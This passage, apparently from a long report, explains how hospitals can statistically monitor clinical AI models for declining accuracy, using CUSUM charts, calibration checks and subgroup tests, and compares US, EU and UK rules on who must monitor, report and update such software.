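| 80% to 70% | 109 | 22 weeks |
| 80% to 75% | about 420 | 84 weeks |

If 4% of admissions involve sepsis, a hospital with five sepsis cases a week admits 125 patients a week, so the hospital in the example is not especially small. While the hospital waits for 109 cases to accumulate, a model whose sensitivity has fallen to 70% misses about 11 more patients than it would have at 80%.

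These figures assume that the original 80% is exact. If it is an estimate from an earlier sample of the same size as the new one, the hospital needs about 231 cases from each period. The hospital must also wait for outcomes to occur and reach the database. Tracking readmissions within 30 days, for example, adds at least a month.

A test with few cases can also give false reassurance. After five weeks, the hospital has 25 cases, and the test would detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% only about a third of the time. A report that sensitivity "has not significantly declined" would then be almost no evidence that the model is still safe. To show that it is, the hospital needs enough cases to make the margin of error narrow and rule out a fall of τ or more.

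Measuring sensitivity also requires finding the patients the system missed, which becomes harder when software signs off normal scans without a radiologist. The usual audits of disagreements between the software and radiologists are then impossible, and *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

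Dolin and colleagues discuss two ways to obtain labels with less delay or effort. A hospital can use an outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or a diagnosis from billing codes. But a substitute can differ systematically from the real outcome, as cost differed from medical need. Reviewers can also focus on patients whose outcomes would be most informative, such as those about whom the model is least certain. The model will probably do worse on these patients, so the hospital has to correct for the selection before it estimates overall accuracy.

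Sharing results between hospitals can save far more time. Ten hospitals with five cases a week each would collect 109 cases in just over two weeks. Pooling works for a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad update from the vendor. If only one hospital has changed its laboratory codes, including cases from the other nine makes the fault harder to detect.

### Adding up small signs of decline

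A test after every 109 cases ignores the evidence that accumulates along the way. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a running total each week:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k).

Here x_t is the number of cases missed in week t, and k is an allowance somewhat above the number expected when the model works well. The total rises in weeks with more than k missed cases and falls in weeks with fewer, but never goes below zero. The hospital investigates when the total exceeds a limit h.

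With five cases a week, a model with 80% sensitivity misses one case a week on average, and a model with 70% sensitivity misses 1.5. The hospital might therefore choose k = 1.25 and h = 4:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 4.75 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 8 because several poor weeks occur close together. No single week is remarkable, since a sound model would miss three or more of five cases about once every 17 weeks.

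With these settings, the chart takes roughly three months on average to detect a fall to 70% and produces a false alarm about once every two years. Detection is faster than waiting 22 weeks, partly because the settings allow more false alarms. Over 22 weeks, the chart has about a one in six chance of raising a false alarm for a sound model, compared with 5% for the single test. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real problems.

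The number of missed cases can also rise because patients have become harder to diagnose. A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by comparing each result with its expected probability for that patient. Errors in the recorded patient data make this adjustment less accurate.

### Checking calibration

Calibration uses every patient's outcome, including those who stay well, so it can reveal some problems sooner than sensitivity does. The simplest check compares the number of events with the sum of the predicted risks. If the predictions for 500 patients add up to 50 deaths and 70 patients die, the model has underestimated the average risk. An excess this large would occur by chance much less than 1% of the time.

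The average can be right even when the individual predictions are wrong. A fuller check fits a line to the logarithms of the odds:

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds).

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. The intercept shows whether predicted risks are generally too high or too low, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. If the two groups are the same size, the average prediction is correct, but a doctor who relied on the 10% prediction would greatly underestimate the patient's risk.

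*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study that followed clinical AI systems over time, found that loss of calibration was consistently an early sign of failure. It recommends recalculating the calibration intercept or slope at regular intervals, even if some outcomes are late or missing. This is sensible as long as the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones. For example, if deaths reach the database within a day but healthy patients' records take a month, the latest figures will overstate the risk of death.

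*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, supports checking a model's calibration separately from its ability to rank patients. It cites a study by Chi and colleagues in which calibration deteriorated while ranking stayed relatively stable. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the decline. However, a change in calibration does not always mean that the model has become worse, because treatment can lower the observed rate of events.

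### Checking groups of patients

An overall figure can hide a severe failure in a small group. Suppose a tenth of the patients with sepsis belong to a minority group, and the model's sensitivity for them falls from 80% to 40%. If it stays at 80% for everyone else, overall sensitivity falls only to 76%. A hospital with five sepsis cases a week would need almost 650 cases, or about two and a half years, to detect that drop reliably.

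If the hospital tests the group separately, ten cases are enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 40%. The hospital would raise an alarm if the model caught five or fewer of the ten, which happens about 3% of the time at 80% sensitivity and 83% of the time at 40%. The group has one case every two weeks, so this takes about 20 weeks. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, would require 109 cases from the group, which would take more than four years.

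Monitoring a system's performance in a group of patients works only if the hospital has chosen the right group and records who belongs to it. Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the group with the largest fall in performance, subject to a minimum size. Such a search can find groups nobody thought to check, such as older women examined on one scanner. But a search through hundreds of groups will almost always find one that did badly by chance, so the hospital has to confirm the result on new patients.

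### False alarms when a hospital watches many measures

A hospital with several models, each with many inputs and patient groups, can have hundreds of measures to watch. If it tests 20 independent measures each month at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm that month even if nothing has changed. Staff who investigate false alarms most months may start to ignore them, just as clinicians ignore poor alerts.

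The hospital can keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% by testing each of the 20 measures at 0.25%. But detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% then takes 228 cases instead of 109, or 46 weeks instead of 22. Dolin and colleagues suggest less strict methods, which limit the expected share of alarms that are false. It also helps to separate a few measures that require action from a longer list that staff look at only when they investigate.

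In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform with two commercial AI products for chest X-rays at two British NHS trusts. They used stored X-rays rather than X-rays from current patients. The platform processes images inside each trust and shares only summary results. The first and last of the paper's twelve authors are affiliated with the company that makes the platform.

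The researchers used two CUSUM charts for each finding that a product can report, one to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive result and the other to detect a halving. They adjusted for age and sex, and used 5,000 simulations to set each chart's limit so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. Four charts signalled a change. For example, one product reported a mass in the centre of the chest more often than expected. But the researchers did not correct for the number of charts, and 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average. They acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance.

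The platform also flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one trust as unusual. About 90% of these had a problem with image quality, most often poor positioning, so the method is useful for finding bad images. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag somewhat under a tenth of similar images, so the number flagged is not evidence of a decline.

This part of the analysis was impossible at the other trust because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the researchers tried to retrieve them too late. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow decline has to keep its inputs, scores and version numbers for much longer.

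### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

When outcome data are scarce, a hospital can monitor how often clinicians agree with the software. In the British study, four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's results in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, agreement did not change over time. At the other, the modelled agreement rate rose from roughly 70% to more than 80%. The rise could be due to automation bias or to readers learning when the products were right, and agreement rates cannot distinguish the two without confirmed diagnoses.

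Checking whether other models agree with a system's output gives an immediate result that does not depend on a clinician. Researchers at Stanford trained five models to check a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain. If few of the five agree with the product, the radiologist gets a warning to look more closely. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on nearly 3,000 scans.

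Warnings from the checking models improved accuracy when the product reported a bleed, whether bleeds were common or rare. When it reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, false warnings often outweighed the benefit. Suppose the product reports no bleed on 1,000 scans, and 10 of them contain one. If the checking models flag 8 of the 10 errors and 10% of the 990 correct results, the radiologist gets 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones.

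This method is practical for a hospital that buys its software, because it doesn't require access to the product's internals. But the five models need labelled scans for training, and they tended to fail on very faint bleeds and on features that look like bleeding. Radiologists also find these cases difficult, so the method is least reliable on the scans where they most need help.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

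In the 2024 survey of US hospitals, 79% of those with predictive AI had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after installation. This includes the 58% that had done so for most or all of their models, a figure that some reviews quote as the total. Another 18% did not know whether they had, which leaves about 3% that reported doing neither.

These figures probably overstate monitoring in practice, because even a yearly look at alert counts could qualify. Published studies show much less monitoring. Of the 18 studies that El Arab and colleagues found by February 2026, only a few covered monitoring in live use, and radiology was overrepresented. Hospitals rarely publish routine checks, so the true amount of monitoring must lie between what these figures and the published studies suggest.

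Information from developers is also scarce. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. Some companies may have plans that do not appear in public documents.

Cost is an obstacle to monitoring. In a KFF Health News article republished by Scientific American, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The figure was hypothetical, but a hospital does need staff to interpret alarms as well as software to produce them. Tracking run counts and missing values costs little, so a small hospital can reasonably start there and reserve chart reviews for models whose errors could do the most harm.

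### What to do after an alarm

Hospitals have few agreed rules for when to act. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that both the thresholds for action and the responses were poorly standardised. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026) gives two examples of thresholds: a difference in accuracy between patient groups of more than 10%, and a population stability index above 0.25. The index compares the shares of patients in each category before (p) and now (q):

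PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p).

If the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30%, the index is only 0.05. With just two age groups, over 80 and everyone else, the share would have to reach about 43% to trigger the alarm. A model that works poorly for very old patients could do considerable harm long before that, so a hospital should base its threshold on the expected harm rather than on a conventional number.

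The investigation should begin with the explanations that are easiest to check. Staff can check whether the data feed is complete, whether the laboratory or the vendor changed something, and whether the label still means the same thing. They can then compare the system's accuracy before and after the change and in different groups of patients. If patients might be in danger in the meantime, the hospital can warn clinicians, restrict the system to patients for whom it still works, or switch off its alerts and let it run silently so that staff can still compare its scores with outcomes.

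If the data feed is faulty, repairing it may be enough, and retraining the model on the faulty data would make the problem permanent. If the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, the hospital or developer can recalibrate it. Suppose the true odds have become 1.5 times the predicted odds for every patient. Adding ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to the model's intercept changes a predicted risk of 10% to 14% and one of 40% to 50%. The ranking stays the same, so recalibration cannot help a model that no longer separates sick patients from healthy ones.

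*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 review about diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with such adjustments to the intercept and slope and retraining the model, partially or fully, only if necessary. The adjustments need less data and are easier to check than retraining. Retraining can restore the ranking, but the model can also learn the effects of its own earlier alerts.

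Subasri and colleagues compared different schedules for retraining their Toronto model. Updating it when the detector found a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and recent data worked better than a longer history. They appear to have tuned these schedules on the same 18 months they used for the comparison, which would make the results look better than they should. They report that updating improved the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. The original model's AUROC would then have been 0.56 at most, but it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe, so the 0.44 is probably a misprint.

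A retrained model can fail in new ways, so the hospital should test it on recent patients, including groups for which the old model performed poorly, and keep the old version in case it needs to switch back. The hospital also has to set new baselines for its monitoring charts, because the existing limits are based on the old model's performance.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* (2026) recommends choosing between review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal according to the level of risk. Withdrawal is right if the system does more harm than good, compared with the care patients would receive without it, and nobody can repair it soon. A sepsis model whose sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70% may still find patients whom busy staff would overlook. But a model that mostly repeats what doctors already know can be withdrawn even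 if its accuracy has never declined.

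## Who must monitor, report and update

A US hospital that finds that its sepsis model has gradually become less accurate can switch the model off and usually has no duty to tell a regulator. Manufacturers have wider duties, but only for software that counts as a medical device. Much decision support software does not, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can learn of many errors only if someone reports them voluntarily.

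### The four US criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance for industry:

| The software must | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from systems that measure the body | Uses a single potassium result | Analyses a CT scan |
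| Display, analyse or print medical information | Matches a diagnosis to a clinical guideline | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Ranks several treatment options | Advises the patient directly |
| Let the professional review the basis of the advice independently, without relying mainly on the software | Names its guideline, inputs and missing data | Sounds an alarm for an emergency |

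The first criterion depends partly on how often a patient's measurements are taken. FDA treats a single blood sugar result as medical information, but treats a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings are also a pattern, so a program that uses them to warn that a ward patient is deteriorating is a device.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, training data and validation results in plain language, and that the software flag missing or unexpected values. Urgent advice fails the criterion however well the developer explains it, because clinicians have too little time to check it. FDA bases this on automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure.

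The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the law in other ways. The government can also issue a formal order withdrawing the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. The criteria in the law stayed the same. The most important change is for software that gives a single recommendation, which still fails the third criterion. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

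The same policy can cover a single risk score, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA briefing in March. FDA also now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion, and clarified that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern.

A small change in what a program predicts can bring it under FDA oversight. FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours, FDA oversees it. But Aneesh Deoras, one of the FDA officials at the briefing, said that not every 24-hour prediction fails the fourth criterion. He also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that a language model can qualify for the exemption if clinicians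 can review the basis of its advice.

Developers have to judge many cases themselves, although they can ask FDA for a decision. They may need to test whether clinicians can really review the advice, but FDA has no specific recommendations on what the test should show.

### Two tools for the same patient

The FDA lists software that sounds an alarm when a patient's record suggests sepsis as an example of a medical device. If a hospital's software misses a patient who then dies, and someone suspects that the missed alarm contributed, both the hospital and the manufacturer must report the death.

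The second program recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA lists this among the software for which it does not intend to enforce the rules, as long as the recommendation is the only appropriate one and the other criteria are met. Here too, the patient may die if the program overlooks a recent hospital stay and recommends a drug that does not work against the infection, but FDA does not intend to enforce any duty to report the death. If the program instead offered a ranked list of antibiotics and met the other criteria, it would not be a device.

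Many hand-written rules are exempt too. FDA's examples include reminders for preventive care and a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. The faulty digoxin alert at Partners HealthCare closely resembled that warning, and the lead-test reminder that failed for 850 days was for preventive care. Today, no one would normally have to report either fault, even if it harmed a patient.

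### Arguments over lighter rules

Critics of FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the law and had held back useful software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that these critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. The new policy on single recommendations answers a sensible objection that developers should not have to add inferior options to avoid regulation when only one treatment is appropriate.

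Hospitals also benefit from light rules when they build their own tools. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that hospitals often build decision support for a particular problem and may need it for only six months. A long approval process could outlast the need. Device reports reveal few of the errors in decision support, so extending them to every reminder would add a lot of paperwork while perhaps revealing little.

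The argument against lighter rules is that they rely on clinicians to catch errors. FDA worries about automation bias mainly in emergencies, but the experiments described earlier also found it outside emergencies, including when wrong advice came with citations. A language model that shows its sources may therefore meet the fourth criterion and still mislead its users.

Software could be exempt from review before sale but still subject to reporting requirements afterwards. Keeping a file of complaints and reporting serious injuries costs far less than a full application. FDA could probably require both without a new law for software that gives a single recommendation, because that software remains a device and the agency has only chosen not to enforce the rules. Congress would have to pass a law to require them for software that meets all four criteria.

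### Planning updates in advance

When monitoring reveals an error in a regulated device, FDA requirements can delay the correction. The manufacturer must normally make a new submission to FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to approve certain future changes together with the original device, in a predetermined change control plan.

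Under FDA's guidance on these plans, the manufacturer should describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the agreed procedure and the device keeps its intended use. A plan can also allow different versions for different hospitals, which would suit a sepsis model that needs local training.

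For example, a plan for a sepsis model with 80% sensitivity might require the manufacturer to check its performance every three months. If sensitivity falls below 75% in a large enough sample, the manufacturer retrains the model on data from recent patients. It may release the new version only if sensitivity returns to at least 80% on patients the model has not seen, specificity falls by no more than one percentage point, and the model performs no worse than before for any major group of patients. If the new version fails the test, the manufacturer keeps the old one in use or withdraws it.

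The plan links monitoring to correction only for problems the manufacturer anticipated. If the label was wrong from the start, as when the care-management algorithm predicted cost instead of medical need, retraining and testing on the same label would repeat the error in every new version. The manufacturer also needs recent outcomes from hospitals, and has to account for patients whose outcomes changed because of the model's alerts.

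More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The American Hospital Association would like FDA to let a manufacturer with a detailed monitoring plan cover more medical uses in one application. It argues that manufacturers often have to submit several applications for the same technology and pass the fees on to hospitals. Fewer applications would save money, but a plan to monitor future performance is weaker evidence for a new use than a test of that use.

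### The FDA contract with ECRI

FDA has started to fund monitoring that does not depend on individual reports. On 3 December 2026, the safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced a contract to measure how AI devices perform in US hospitals. It plans to recruit a group of hospitals, analyse 12 months of performance data from them and publish the results in an online tool with dashboards. It will also test selected devices in its own laboratory and publish the evaluations.

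None of these results exist yet. Hospital recruitment continues through March 2027. If the 12 months begin only after that, the data will not be complete until spring 2028, although hospitals could provide older records sooner. Health Data Management reports that when ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, first mentioned the contract in November, he did not name any hospitals or give its value or a timetable.

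The project could provide the comparison between hospitals that adverse-event reports lack. But hospitals that volunteer probably have better data and more staff than most, so the results may be too favourable. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and ECRI has not announced how many it will follow. Decision support that does not count as a device is outside the project's stated scope.

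The contract also leaves open who must act on a bad result. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before installing a device, who can override it, who can suspend it across a unit and who can declare it safe again. A public dashboard will help little if everyone at the hospital assumes someone else is responsible for reading it.

### The disclosure rule that ends in December

Under another US rule, hospitals have until now received some information about predictive models, whether or not the models are medical devices. The rule comes from the federal office for health information technology. This report earlier called the office ASTP, but it is returning to its older name, ONC. It certifies health record systems, and 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024.

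Under a rule that took full effect in 2025, developers of certified systems must give selected users information about the decision support they supply. According to Healthcare Dive, this information, often called a model card, includes the tool's intended use, known risks, inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it. Developers must also manage the risks of predictive models and review their documentation every year.

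The rule is still in force as of 5 December 2026, but on 28 October ONC published a final rule, HTI-5, that removes these requirements. The changes to decision support take effect on 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the change as a way to reduce developers' costs and support innovation. The government expects the whole rule, which covers much more than decision support, to save over $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC also relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

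Model cards are worth keeping even if not every nurse sees them, because the staff who choose and maintain models need the information far more than the clinicians who see the alerts. If a laboratory renames its lactate test, for example, these staff need to know which models use lactate. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the model card requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

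Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, and large ones may succeed. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. Commenters warned that developers might sell the removed features to hospitals as optional extras. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, so hospitals may have to pay for information that used to come with certified products.

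HTI-5 keeps the requirement that certified systems let users electronically record feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, which mostly means rules derived from clinical guidelines. The requirement does not cover predictive models, whose errors clinicians find harder to recognise and report.

Three weeks after ONC published the rule, Schabacker told a conference that suppliers should give hospitals something like a nutrition label for each AI device. Developers can still provide such labels voluntarily, and those that sell regulated devices must meet FDA's separate labelling requirements.

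### Duties in the European Union

European law treats more decision support software as medical devices than US law does. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software counts as a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of exempt software. The antibiotic program would also very likely be a device in Europe, because the Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

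Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life and update their assessment of its benefits and risks. They have to report serious incidents faster than in the United States. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. The deadlines for manufacturers in Great Britain are similar:

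| Event | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious injury | 30 days | Usually 15 days | Usually 15 days |
| Significant rise in less serious incidents | No separate trend report | Trend report | Trend report |

All three places set shorter deadlines for some urgent dangers. Trend reports suit decision support better than reports of single events, but the manufacturer can calculate a trend only if someone notices and records the incidents.

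The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Article 72 requires the developer to have a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. Manufacturers can build this into the monitoring they already do under the device rules. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents, but for medical devices this covers only violations of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Manufacturers still report deaths and injuries under the device rules.

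The Act also requires hospitals to monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, tell the developer and the authorities if they find a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to investigate a slow decline in the system's performance.

These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, after a 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2027. Until then, European hospitals and manufacturers work mainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which gives manufacturers most of the duty to monitor.

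### Duties in the United Kingdom

New monitoring rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. Each manufacturer must have a plan for collecting experience with its device, investigate incidents, look for trends and review the results regularly. The rules apply to all kinds of medical devices and include no accuracy measures specific to AI. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In England, a separate safety standard requires health organisations to manage the clinical risks of the software they introduce, including software that does not count as a device. They must keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee the work. A hospital therefore has a reason to record a faulty reminder that no device regulator would hear about. But it can keep a careful log without measuring how many patients a model misses.

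### The dispute over generative devices

In the United States, deciding who should monitor became more urgent in 2026 because FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. FDA published a discussion paper on 18 August and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper is not a draft rule and creates no duties.

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of a generative AI medical device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test doctors, first on standard tasks and then in clinical use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

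This exchange is reasonable only if someone does the monitoring, and provider groups want that to be the developer. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

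Business groups accept that generative devices need oversight but want to limit the obligations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports FDA's two measures of risk but does not want them to determine automatically which approval process a device needs. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for tests of specific medical tasks instead of general "competency". It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories rather than the risks. The existing rules already create this incentive, since a developer might escape oversight if its software predicts heart problems over a year instead of a day.

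CTA, a trade association for technology companies, told FDA before this dispute that few established protocols covered who should monitor generative tools after installation, and how. It recommended partnerships between the agency, developers and health care organisations, and opposed burdensome mandates. Partnerships can produce useful methods, but developers with the worst products have the least reason to join if participation is voluntary.

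The sides disagree most about how much a clinician's review reduces a device's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the risk should depend partly on whether a qualified person reviews the device's output before anyone acts on it. If FDA agrees, a developer could face lighter requirements because a doctor is supposed to catch the errors. Provider groups have good reason to object, since the experiments show that doctors miss many errors. Schabacker similarly argues that a hospital can require a doctor to look at each X-ray but needs an audit to find out how often the doctor catches a serious error.

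Developers cannot evaluate these tools alone, and provider groups overstate their case if they mean otherwise. A developer knows which version is running and what instructions it contains, but needs the hospital to report what happened to the patient. Many developers also do not control the underlying language model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to include this model as well as the finished product. A developer could rerun fixed test cases whenever its supplier changes the model, which would be much more efficient than every hospital doing so.

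### Who has the data, skill and money

No single group has everything it needs to monitor decision support:

| | Data | Skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Versions and test results, but seldom patients' outcomes | Knows the model, but not each hospital's routines | Can spread the cost over all customers |
| Large hospital | Scores, treatments and outcomes of its own patients | Often has data specialists | Must pay for monitoring many products |
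| Small hospital | The same kinds of records, but few cases | Often has no staff for this work | Has little to spare |
| FDA | Event reports, but not how often hospitals use a device | Can compare products | Depends on public funds |

The American Hospital Association wants developers to be responsible for the continuing quality of the tools they sell. It proposes standards for what developers must measure, which results require further investigation and what developers must tell users. It says that rural and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many have not introduced it for that reason. But the association also wants FDA to exempt non-device decision support from these standards. The exemption would protect hospitals that build their own tools, but it would also free commercial developers from monitoring the same kind of software.

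A small hospital with one sepsis case a week would need just over two years to collect the 109 cases in the earlier example, even if it could afford an excellent statistician. It would therefore have to pool its results with other hospitals.

The most practical arrangement is for hospitals to supply outcomes and report local changes, while the developer combines the data, pays for the analysis and sends every customer the results. An independent body should check a sample, because developers benefit from good results and can unintentionally choose a label that makes their model look better than it is, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. European law comes closer to this arrangement than US law, but it does not guarantee that hospitals will share outcomes. US hospitals can try to write the same duties into their contracts, and small hospitals that buy the same product could negotiate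 together.
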